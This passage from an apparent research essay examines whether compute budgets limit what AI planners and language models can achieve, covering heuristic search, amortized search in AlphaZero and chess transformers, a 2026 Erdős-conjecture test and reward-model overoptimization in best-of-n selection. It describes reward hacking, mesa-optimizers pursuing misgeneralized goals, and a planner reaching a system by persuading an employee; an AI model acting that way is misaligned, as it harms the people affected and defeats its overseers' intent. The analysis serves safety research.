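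A route planner that minimizes driving distance can make similar savings with A*, a search algorithm that Hansen and Zhou (2007) explain in *Anytime Heuristic Search*. For each partial route, A* adds the distance so far to a heuristic estimate of the remaining distance, which could be the straight-line distance to the destination. It always extends the route with the lowest total. If the heuristic never overestimates, the first complete route that A* selects for extension is the shortest.

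Suppose a problem has ten steps, ten options at each step, equal step costs and only one sequence that reaches the goal. If the heuristic always estimates zero, A* has to open every partial plan of up to nine steps, about 1.1 billion nodes. If the heuristic is perfect, A* opens ten nodes, one for each step. Both searches return the same plan, but a cap of 25 nodes would stop the first almost immediately and have no effect on the second. Producing a perfect heuristic may have taken a lot of computation, usually in training, which a cap on search nodes doesn't count.

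### The extreme plan that comes first

An extreme plan may also take hardly any search to find because it is simple to state. "Make as many paper clips as possible" is seven words long. A moderate plan is usually longer because it has to specify how many paper clips to make, how much material to use and when to stop. A planner that considers short plans first may therefore reach the extreme plan before any moderate one.

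Suppose the van's planner can choose one of ten speeds for each of five legs. "Drive at top speed throughout" sets all five with one instruction. If the reference distribution gives every combination of speeds the same probability, this plan has 16.6 bits. A sensible plan, with a lower speed near the school and a higher one on the ring road, needs several separate instructions. A planner with time to write only one plan could easily produce the top-speed plan.

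An artificial planner can find extreme plans early, for example if it tries plans in order of length or starts with the highest setting of every control. The intuition that extreme plans take longer to find is based on people, such as careful dispatchers, who think of ordinary routes first because they have experience with them.

Some mild plans are short too, such as "do nothing" or "take the usual route". Which plan the planner finds first depends on how it represents plans and what it has learned to prefer, so simplicity doesn't always favour extreme plans. A stronger objection is that making as many paper clips as possible is only a goal, and most of the work is in figuring out how to achieve it. A tight budget might leave the planner with an extreme goal and no way to carry it out. This objection holds when execution is difficult, but not when one instruction is enough, as with the van's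 speed. Even a vague plan can cause harm if the planner passes it to people or programs with larger budgets.

### A haystack without clues

Guided search relies on structure in the problem, which some problems lack. The standard example is a needle in a haystack, in which one plan scores 1 and all the others score 0. A score of 0 rules out only the plan that was tried. No searcher can do better than trying plans one by one without repeating any, which takes (N + 1)/2 evaluations on average for N plans. If a plan consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, that is about 6 × 10²⁹ evaluations, which would take about 20 trillion years at a billion per second.

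This is a lower bound on the amount of search needed. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out that it applies to every black-box algorithm, including all hill climbers, evolutionary algorithms and ant-colony methods. The table compares the needle with other problems in Doerr's survey. Each problem has 100 choices and a single best plan, so finding that plan counts as 100 bits if all plans are equally likely in the reference distribution.

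| What the score reveals | Evaluations needed to find the best plan |
|---|---|
| Exactly which choices are right | 2 |
| The number of right choices | Roughly 30 |
| The number of right choices before the first wrong one, in a known order | About 50 |
| Whether a change to any one choice is an improvement | At most 101 |
| The way to a plan that differs from the best in up to three choices, but nothing more | About 83,000 |
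| Only whether the plan is the best | About 6 × 10²⁹ |

The number of evaluations depends on how much a plan's score reveals about other plans.

Order in the ordinary sense isn't enough to make needles rare. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) studied how well optimizers do when simple objectives are more likely than complicated ones. It found only a small advantage over exhaustive search for very large problems, because a needle is easy to describe but hard to find. The paper adds that the constants in these results are probably very small in practice, so the results give little reason for pessimism about optimization.

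The no free lunch theorems, which rule out an algorithm that is efficient at everything, are a weaker general objection than they seem, because their conditions are restrictive. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if all objectives in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms do equally well on average only when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the plans always produces an objective in the set. With ten plans that each pass or fail, there are 1,024 possible objectives. A closed set that contains one objective with three passes must contain all the others with three passes, and the same holds for every other number of passes, so only 2¹¹ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of objectives are closed.

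Driving times are not closed under permutation. Adding a short detour to a fast route usually produces another fairly fast route, and randomly shuffling the times among routes would destroy this pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share much of their structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. Where the theorem doesn't apply, some algorithms do better than others on average, but all of them may still be slow.

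### Structure that is hard to use

A problem can have plenty of structure that no searcher can exploit with little compute. Many planning problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Even the more modest aim of finding a plan that no single change would improve, rather than the best plan overall, can take many evaluations. *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (2011) reports that with n yes-or-no choices, the worst-case number of evaluations grows like 2^(n/2) × √n, which is about 10¹⁶ for 100 choices.

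Knowing something about the problem's structure may not help either. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) considers planners that are given a set of features for every action. The true long-term value of each action is a weighted sum of its features, so the planner only has to find the weights. In the worst case, finding a good action still takes exponentially many queries.

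Heuristics have a similar weakness. Helmert and Röger showed in *How Good Is Almost Perfect?* that even with a heuristic that is never wrong by more than a small constant, A* must open exponentially many nodes in several standard planning problems, including some that have fast special-purpose solutions. In one of these problems, called Gripper, a robot carries balls between rooms. It can move them in almost any order, so A* has to rule out a vast number of partial plans that look about equally good. But Alexander Russell and his colleagues proved that a reasonably accurate heuristic reduces the number of options A* effectively has to consider at each step, provided there aren't too many near-optimal solutions.

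However, Helmert and Röger's result concerns the work needed to find the best plan and prove that it is the best, and a plan can be extreme without being the best. Hansen and Zhou describe weighted A*, which multiplies the heuristic by a number w above 1 and so favours partial plans that seem close to the goal. If the original heuristic never overestimates, the resulting plan's cost is at most w times the lowest possible cost. With w = 1.05 and a fastest route of 60 minutes, the planner would return a route of 63 minutes or less. Weighted search often finds a nearly optimal solution in a small fraction of the time that A* needs. Hansen and Zhou also observe that their anytime version usually finds the best solution before it can prove that no better one exists, so stopping it early may prevent the proof without changing the plan.

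We can also infer little about typical problems from worst-case results. Having many near-optimal plans slows down A*, but it makes finding one of them easier. A particular problem may still be hard even though worst cases are rare, so a designer who relies on a budget would have to know which kind of problem the planner faces.

The unit of the budget also matters. Finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other is NP-hard, but Doerr explains that a black-box searcher needs at most n(n−1)/2 + 1 evaluations for a network of n people. It tests every pair, works out the answer without further evaluations, and then submits it as its last evaluation. For 100 people, this takes 4,951 evaluations, but working out the answer may take exponentially long. A cap on evaluations alone would miss nearly all of the work, so a cap on total computing steps would be much more restrictive.

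### Scores that point the wrong way

Partial scores can also mislead. Suppose the fastest route starts by driving away from the destination to reach a motorway. A planner that keeps only the highest-scoring first step will reject this route, however many options it scores later. It then returns a reasonable route through town instead of the best of 10¹⁰ plans.

Computer scientists study this problem with jump functions. In a typical example, a plan's score is the number of right choices it makes, except that plans one to three choices away from the best plan score zero. A simple evolutionary algorithm, which makes a few random changes and keeps improvements, climbs to the edge of this gap and then has to correct the four remaining wrong choices at once. With 100 choices, it needs on the order of 100 million evaluations. Yet Doerr reports that when the number of choices, n, is large, the best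 black-box searcher needs only about 2n/log₂ n evaluations, the same as without the gap. It works out where the best plan must be from the scores of distant plans.

The gap is more of an obstacle if the other scores don't point to the best plan. In another version, which accounts for the 83,000 evaluations in the table, the best plan is somewhere within three choices of the place they point to, and the scores don't indicate where. Any black-box searcher has to try at least about half of the 166,751 possibilities on average, but a program that evaluates 10,000 plans a second would do that in about eight seconds.

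Misleading scores thus weaken some searchers much more than others. An engineer who sees one planner get stuck on ordinary routes can't conclude that every planner with the same budget would. One that remembers rejected options, or looks several steps ahead before choosing, may find the motorway.

Another objection is that the planner searches a model, and a harmful plan that works in the model may fail in the real world. If each step of a ten-step plan works as predicted 90% of the time, the whole plan works only 35% of the time. Plans that depend on long chains of precise events should therefore often fail, however good the search. Chalumeau and colleagues accept that simulated scores can differ from real ones in areas such as robotics and protein design, but argue that improving the simulated score can still help considerably.

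Unpredictability limits what a planner can achieve with a complicated scheme, but it protects less well against harm, because a failed plan can do as much damage as a successful one. A van driving at top speed is dangerous even if traffic cancels out the time saved. A planner can also observe the result of each step and plan again, so it doesn't have to predict all ten steps at the start. And crude plans, like driving faster on every leg, don't need accurate predictions.

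### Which harmful plans are hard to find

A compute budget reliably limits what a planner can achieve when three conditions hold: near misses score no better than other failures, the planner doesn't already know where to look, and no easier plan achieves much the same result. Passwords are designed to meet the first two conditions. A login page rejects a guess with one wrong character in the same way it rejects complete nonsense, so guessing a random 128-bit key takes about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average. But the third condition can still fail, because a planner that wants to get into the system could instead write a convincing message to an employee who has the key. The planner has clues to guide its search for that message, since some messages are visibly more convincing than others.

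Harmful plans that result from a flawed proxy usually don't meet the first condition. The van gains a fraction of a second for each small reduction in its safety margin, and the software agent in Marklund and colleagues' example gets slightly fewer shutdowns each time it loosens a threshold on the electricity grid. Every step toward the harmful plan improves the score, so hill climbing finds it easily. If the neglected variables don't interact much, the number of evaluations should be closer to the delivery round's 101 than to the number needed to find a needle. Plans like delivering contaminated feed need no search, since they were the ordinary choice to begin with.

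Harmful plans that have several steps and earn no reward until the end are more likely to require a minimum compute budget to find. To clear the high street with a fake road closure, a planner would have to forge a notice, submit it to the right office and get it onto drivers' maps. No step saves any time on its own. A hill climber that knew nothing about roads or offices would probably never find the combination with a small budget.

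Designers can create some protection of this kind by making scores less informative. If an evaluation can return only k different results, a black-box searcher gets at most log₂ k bits of information from it. Ten pass-or-fail evaluations provide at most ten bits, far too few to identify one plan among 2¹⁰⁰ if the searcher starts with no information about which plan it is. Coarse scores would also make good plans harder to find.

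All of these lower bounds depend on the searcher's ignorance. Doerr notes that a single, known objective has a black-box complexity of one, because some searcher tries the best plan first. A planner that already knows how road closures work doesn't need trial and error to find the fake notice, and may propose it on the first attempt.

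## Search already paid for in training

A planner that searches in the right places has usually learned to do so in training. Amortized search is search done earlier, usually in training, whose results a model can now use with little computation. Suppose the delivery firm trains a model on millions of simulated rounds and rewards short driving times. At first the model tries the pedestrian street on one route in 8,192, as rarely as a careful dispatcher would. Each success makes the route more likely, and by the end of training the model might propose it in half of its first drafts. Even with a cap of 40 tokens, enough to write one route, the model would then produce the pedestrian route half the time.

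The np bound on blind sampling still holds, but training has changed p. The pedestrian route has 13 bits of optimization relative to the careful dispatchers, but only 1 bit relative to the trained model's own proposals. The other 12 bits came from training, so a cap on deliberation doesn't cover them.

### Two places to search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes between being optimized for something and optimizing for it. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. Most networks that label images are like the bottle cap. The training process, which the paper calls the base optimizer, searched through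 possible settings of the network, and the network applies the result. But training can also produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that runs its own search.

A compute budget on each decision limits only the second kind of search. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the next part of the same work, suggest that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum number of bits of optimization, which can come from either place. In their simplified model, a system faces N different situations, and each needs a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits in total. Producing a network that can search for x bits' worth of improvement in each situation uses up f(x) of them, and training divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation therefore gets

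x + (P − f(x))/N

Suppose P is a million bits, and a network that can do 20 bits of search uses 100,000 of them. If the van's planner handles 1,000 towns, learned habits alone provide 1,000 bits per town, and the searching network provides 920. With 100,000 towns, habits provide 10 bits per town and the searching network provides 29. The two are equal at 5,000 towns.

If a budget cuts the search to 5 bits and the network still takes as much optimization to produce, habits remain the better choice up to 20,000 towns. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that a penalty on running time favors doing more of the computation in advance, during training. A firm that trains its planner under a tight budget may therefore get a planner with better habits rather than a milder one. The model is very rough, as they acknowledge, and its assumption that situations have nothing in common is especially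 doubtful.

### Sixty thousand positions a second

Board games provide the clearest measurements of this effect because ratings put playing strength on a common scale. In the Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% in games between them.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search simulates many continuations, favoring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has tried less often. The program chooses its move based on how often the search tried each one. Training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to those frequencies and its estimates closer to the actual results of the games. The next search uses the improved network, so it can find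 better moves with the same number of simulations. The network learns to suggest immediately moves that previously took a search to find.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, a leading chess program, at one minute per move. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. According to ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last*, many people complained that the conditions had crippled Stockfish.

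The final version of the research, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), describes a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had when it won the computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six, examining 60,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 60 million. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of Stockfish's time, according to chess24.

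The number of positions exaggerates the difference in work, because AlphaZero ran a large neural network on every position and had four TPUs (Google's specialized AI chips) in addition to 44 processor cores. But the network was good because of earlier training, which neither the clock nor the position count included. Some 5,000 TPUs had generated practice games for about nine hours, or 45,000 chip-hours, compared with the roughly 12 chip-hours that AlphaZero could use in one match game. Spread over a million games, the practice comes to less than three chip-minutes a game.

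Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far extra training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and tested some of them on a 9 × 9 board with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. At equal strength, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single node. A player that needs 450 units of computation per move would need only 30 after ten times as much training, and two after a hundred times as much. The extra training is done once, and it reduces the computation needed for every later move.

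The exchange surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than in training. Jones's explanation was that a search during play handles only one position, whereas training has to prepare for all of them. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. Hex is therefore less likely to be a special case, although the exchange rate could differ from game to game.

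### Grandmaster chess without looking ahead

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that playing chess adequately arguably required search, so a network that played well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn to do something like a tree search internally.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without search. They collected the positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of continuous computing. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the estimates. Their program uses it to predict a value for every legal move and plays the move with the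 highest value, without examining any replies.

The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more and don't resign lost positions, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The program also needed a little search to finish some won games. When it rated all of its top five moves more than 99% likely to win, it could keep switching between winning plans, so Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to confirm that the moves won and choose among them.

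They also held a tournament between programs with and without search.

| Program | Average time per move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 4.5 ms | 1777 | 56.1% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move probabilities only | 4.3 ms | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | 57 ms | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 293 ms | 2470 | 95.6% |
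| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 116 ms | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 1,525 ms | 2711 | 99.8% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero's method. Without search, both programs choose a move in less than 5 milliseconds, but Leela's rating is 515 points higher, which predicts that it would score about 95% of the points in a match between them. When Leela's network instead estimated the value of every legal move, without searching further, its rating was 2418, close to AlphaZero's with 400 simulations. Ruoss and colleagues caution against reading too much into comparisons between programs that differ in their inputs and training, but a 5-millisecond cap clearly would not have determined how well a program played.

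Search still helped every program that had it. Removing it lowered Leela's rating by at least 440 points and AlphaZero's by at least 478, as expected if a smaller budget weakens a given searcher. The transformer also remained much weaker than the version of Stockfish used to train it.

Hubinger and colleagues may still be right that the transformer performs some kind of search internally. Small versions played better with more layers, up to about 16, and Ruoss and colleagues note that a deeper network might run more steps of an iterative computation. Under a budget that counts search nodes, the transformer would count as using none, whether or not it searches internally.

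### The same $300 for five models

The chess results come from old systems, but current language models also achieve very different results under the same dollar cap. In September 2026, the research organization Epoch AI released a set of 68 mathematical conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or studied, all unsolved in August. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the test, in which a model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with the same tools and no internet access. An attempt ended when the model succeeded, had spent $300 or had worked for 72 hours.

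OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures in 68 attempts. Its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, solved none, nor did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5. Repeated attempts suggest that the difference was not luck, which two successes alone could not rule out. Including the original run, Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, each time for less than $300. The other four models failed on both problems, though they tried each only once.

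This would have been hard to predict from a general measure of capability. On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, Astra scores 166, Fable 5.1 scores 164 and Sol scores 162, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Astra did not succeed by using more tokens, either. Its two solutions cost $218 and $247 at about twice Sol's prices, so they took fewer tokens than Sol could buy with $300. The models had the same tools and instructions, so the difference in results must come largely from training. It could reflect more training compute, better training methods or both.

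A mistake in the test shows that a cap in dollars can be awkward. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software charged its tokens at Sol's rates. Attempts that should have ended at $300 continued until they had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. Astra had received the wrong figure for its remaining budget throughout, so it might have paced its work differently with the right one.

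Epoch also paid for many further attempts by Astra, some with larger budgets or different settings. These raised the total cost from roughly $20,000 to more than $220,000 and the number of solved conjectures from two to five. The most expensive solution cost $1,384. Another 172 attempts, on 56 other conjectures, produced no solutions. Increasing spending elevenfold thus added three solutions, while replacing Sol with Astra under the same cap added two. These counts are small, and Epoch did not design the extra attempts to measure the effect of spending.

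In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to solve ten open problems would cost about $2,000 at Sol's rates, or $200 per problem. The estimate excludes the work of preparing the manuscripts.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by someone, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that published solutions will eventually enter the training data of new models, which might then need only a few dollars to reproduce a proof that cost hundreds to find. Epoch can correct for this contamination in its benchmark by leaving out the solved problems. A regulator relying on a $300 cap to keep some result out of reach would have no similar fix, because a model that remembers the result can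 use it as well as one that works it out.

### Counting the training as well

One response is to cap training and deliberation compute together, so that a developer can't get around a limit on one by using more of the other. Jones's experiments offer some support for this. Within that family of Hex programs, the best rating for a given amount of training compute rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase, until play was perfect. Results on small boards also predicted results on larger ones. A regulator with such a curve could set a limit on total compute that kept every program in the family below a given rating.

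A single cap on total compute, however, would do little to limit individual decisions. Any total that allowed AlphaZero's 45,000 chip-hours of practice would also allow an enormous amount of search on one move. The regulator would need separate caps for training and for each decision, and would have to account for how much compute per decision extra training can replace. If Jones's rate held, a developer allowed ten times as much training compute would need a per-decision cap one-fifteenth as high to reach the same strength.

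It's also hard to decide what counts as training. The chess transformer learned from 8,864 days of Stockfish's calculations, which would be left out if we measured only the compute used in the training run. Ruoss and colleagues have published the data, so other developers can train on it without running Stockfish. Stockfish 16 evaluates positions with a network trained on an earlier version's estimates, which drew on human chess knowledge. In the Erdős test, every model could consult 476,000 mathematics papers, the product of a great deal of human search. A complete count would have to include generations of human work, and a narrower one would leave out much of the search that makes current systems strong.

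Even if a budget counted all the compute used, the same amount would produce stronger systems over time, because training methods improve. Ruoss and colleagues report that ChessFormer, a transformer from the Leela Chess Zero team, outperforms their own networks of comparable size while using fewer operations. Jones's curve describes one method, and a better method could reach the same rating with less compute. A cap on training can therefore make strong systems more expensive and harder to build for a time, which may be worthwhile, but it doesn't limit what every possible searcher can do.

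### Situations that training never covered

Another response is that training does leave a model with strong habits, but they only work in situations like those in training. In a new situation, the model would have to search, and the compute budget would then limit it. The simplified model of Hubinger and colleagues gives this some support, because in it training can do less for each situation as the world becomes more varied.

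The chess experiments by Ruoss and colleagues include a failure of this kind. They trained their main network only on legal moves, and a separate list of legal moves prevents it from choosing any others during play. When they removed that restriction in a test, the move the network rated highest among all 1,968 possible move codes was legal in only 0.5% of ordinary positions, because it had never learned what to predict for illegal moves. By contrast, a network trained to copy Stockfish's chosen move picked a legal one 99.5% of the time.

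But what a network learns in training can still apply to a new situation. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the transformer's training data, yet it solved 95.4% of the puzzles, each of which required a sequence of correct moves. Many of the same ideas work in different chess positions, so what a network learns from one is useful in others. Similarly, a planner that has learned to use pedestrian streets in 1,000 towns will probably use them in the next town without any search.

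The Erdős conjectures are a harder test, because no solutions existed for a model to memorize. Astra still had to search, working on problem 74 for between 5 and 19 hours in each attempt. On an initial reading, its six disproofs contained three distinct arguments. Its training seems to have made the search efficient enough to finish within the cap. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that solutions to open problems often combine known ideas in a new way, so the conjectures may be closer to the training data than they look. This is less reassuring for regulators than for mathematicians, because a harmful plan can also combine familiar steps in a new way.

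An agent's skill can also carry over to a new situation when the intended goal does not. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might navigate expertly to the red objects. A compute budget tight enough to prevent this could also stop a correctly trained agent from finding the blue doors.

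Novelty offers no protection in routine work. The van serves the same streets every day, so the pedestrian street that the planner learned about in training will come up again.

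## How language models behave under larger and smaller budgets

The Erdős test gave several models the same budget. To find out whether a smaller budget weakens a model's search, researchers vary how much computation a single model may use. They also have to choose what to measure, because the score that guides the system and the quality people want can move in opposite directions.

With 1,000 tokens, a language model can write 25 complete van routes and keep the best, reason about the map at length before writing one route, or build a route a few turns at a time, comparing several continuations at each stage. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, warn against treating these methods as interchangeable, because they fail in different ways. When the model writes many complete routes, a flawed scorer may pick a bad one. A single long line of reasoning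 may start from a mistake, leaving the model with no alternative. A search over partial answers may discard the beginning of a good one.

### Sixty thousand draws

The standard measurements of best-of-n come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Having people judge so many answers would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They had the gold model compare pairs of answers, then used the comparisons to train the flawed scorers, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A language model from the GPT-3 family then wrote many answers to each prompt, and a flawed scorer picked one.

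The flawed scorer's own score kept rising as n grew. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the language model's ordinary output, and α and β depend on the reward model. They chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

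In the formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, where the divergence is four times as large. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so quality declines slowly as n increases. The table shows what the formula implies if quality peaks at 100 draws.

| Draws | Share of the largest possible gain in quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 100% |
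| 1,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 74% |
| About 5 million | 0% |

Setting the cap ten times too high loses 8% of the gain, and setting it ten times too low loses 14%. Lowering the cap always reduces the score that guides the system, but it can improve quality only if the cap starts above the point where quality peaks.

Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold score. A larger language model gained less from best-of-n selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues also trained the language model by reinforcement learning against the same flawed reward models. The gold score again rose and then fell, with a higher peak than under best-of-n but at a much larger divergence. They therefore warn against using divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. For example, a limit of six nats could stop best-of-n well past its peak but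 stop reinforcement learning long before it reaches its own.

### The same draws, different scorers

Later experiments used problems with known answers, so that accuracy could replace the gold model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, write up to 512 answers to each problem, and used a reward model called OASST to choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 draws. On BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. That decline is far steeper than the formula of Gao and colleagues would suggest, so an engineer can't assume that overshooting the peak will always reduce accuracy only slightly.

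Changing the scorer can remove or postpone the decline. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ran best-of-8,192 with the language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with an unselected answer. The MMLU figures cover only its mathematics and chemistry questions. The figures for MMLU and MATH are uncertain by about 4 to 6 points.

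| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

With the OASST reward model, the arithmetic answers were worse after 8,192 draws than after one. With the two largest reward models, the same number of draws still left a clear gain. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. The decline therefore comes from flaws in the reward model, and a number of draws that is safe with one reward model may not be safe with another.

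Quality can also fall from the start. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four possible patterns as n, the number of sampled answers, grows. Quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. They trained reward models of 44 million parameters on comparisons made by a better reward model, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then used the trained models to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, quality rose and then fell. If a reward model's scores conflict with true quality from the start, it is best to draw only one answer.

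Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that quality can have at most one peak or one trough as n grows, which would make the best n easy to find. The theorem seems to need a further condition, because quality can rise, fall and rise again. Suppose an answer is good if its score ranks between the 50th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 45% of the time with one draw, 75% with four, under 2% with 100 and over 99.9% with 100,000. An engineer who stopped at the peak of four draws would be safe, but one who measured quality only at 100,000 draws might wrongly conclude that every smaller budget was safe too.

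Predicting the turning point from the scores is also difficult. For normally distributed scores, Yano and Ishibashi estimate that wrong answers catch up with right ones after about

exp(m² / 2s²) draws

where m is how much higher right answers score on average, and s is how much larger the standard deviation of wrong answers is. If m is 1 and s is 0.25, the estimate is about 3,000 draws. If s is 0.2, it is about 270,000. A small error in measuring the spread can thus move the turning point by a factor of 90.

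### More draws without a harder choice

In best-of-n, the number of answers drawn, n, determines both how much compute the search uses and how strongly it selects for high scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method that draws many answers and accepts one at random, with a probability that grows with how far its score exceeds a threshold. A parameter β limits the factor by which any answer's probability can increase to roughly the highest possible reward divided by β. Once the number of draws is large enough for that β, drawing more doesn't push the choice any further toward the top scores.

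With OASST as the scorer and the best β found, this method raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.9%, while best-of-8,192 lowered it by 5.6%. Both methods could use up to 8,192 draws, so the gentler selection came from β, much as a quantilizer's comes from the fraction of plans it keeps. With the stronger reward models, the two methods did about equally well on GSM8K.

Yu and colleagues changed the score instead. They trained a small network to predict what happens inside the reward model when it processes a typical answer. The network's error is larger for unusual answers, so they subtracted that error from the reward to penalize them. At 512 draws, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Accuracy on BigBench-Hard rose further, to 22.1%, when they ignored the reward and picked the answer with the smallest prediction error. The reward model was apparently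 so unreliable on BigBench-Hard that 512 draws were useful only for finding a typical answer.

These experiments support the idea that a small budget can protect people from the effects of a flawed score, but they measured only average quality on problems with a known answer or a trusted judge. A wrong answer to an arithmetic problem is a mild failure, and none of the experiments measured how often selection produced rare, damaging outputs.

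### Choosing a few words at a time

Selecting among partial answers usually achieves more than selecting among complete ones with the same compute. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) divided each answer into blocks of equal length. At each block, a language model wrote several continuations, a reward model scored the text so far, and the program kept the best. They compared this method with best-of-30, which selects among 30 complete answers, at the same total budget, using eight language models and four sets of prompts. GPT-4.1 judged how often each method's answer beat an ordinary one.

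Blockwise search had the higher win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations. The largest gap was on GSM8K with Mistral-7B, where it won 77% of comparisons and best-of-30 won 54%. The exception was with Pythia-6.9B, the weakest of the eight models at arithmetic, where blockwise search won 19% and best-of-30 won 22%.

In an example by Quamar and colleagues, an answer has four blocks and the budget covers 12 block-length draws. The program did best when it spent most of its draws on the first blocks. The np bound, applied to each block in turn, limits how much more likely any complete answer can become.

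| Use of the 12 draws | Largest increase in an answer's probability |
|---|---|
| Three complete answers | 3 times |
| Three draws for every block | 81 times |
| Six, three, two and one | 36 times |

Spending more on the early blocks lowers this ceiling from 81 to 36, but it gave better answers than the even schedule in the experiments. So a search that can reach more improbable answers won't necessarily find better ones, even with the same budget and model.

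The main comparison varies the search method at a single budget, so it doesn't show whether quality eventually falls when blockwise search gets more computation, as it does for best-of-n. A flawed scorer influences every block, so the decline might start sooner, but a scorer that catches early mistakes could delay it.

### An apple, an orange and some probabilities

A longer line of reasoning usually helps a language model with hard problems, but it can make the model worse at easy ones. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where this happens in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. One prompt tells the model that it has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks for the number of fruits, which is always two.

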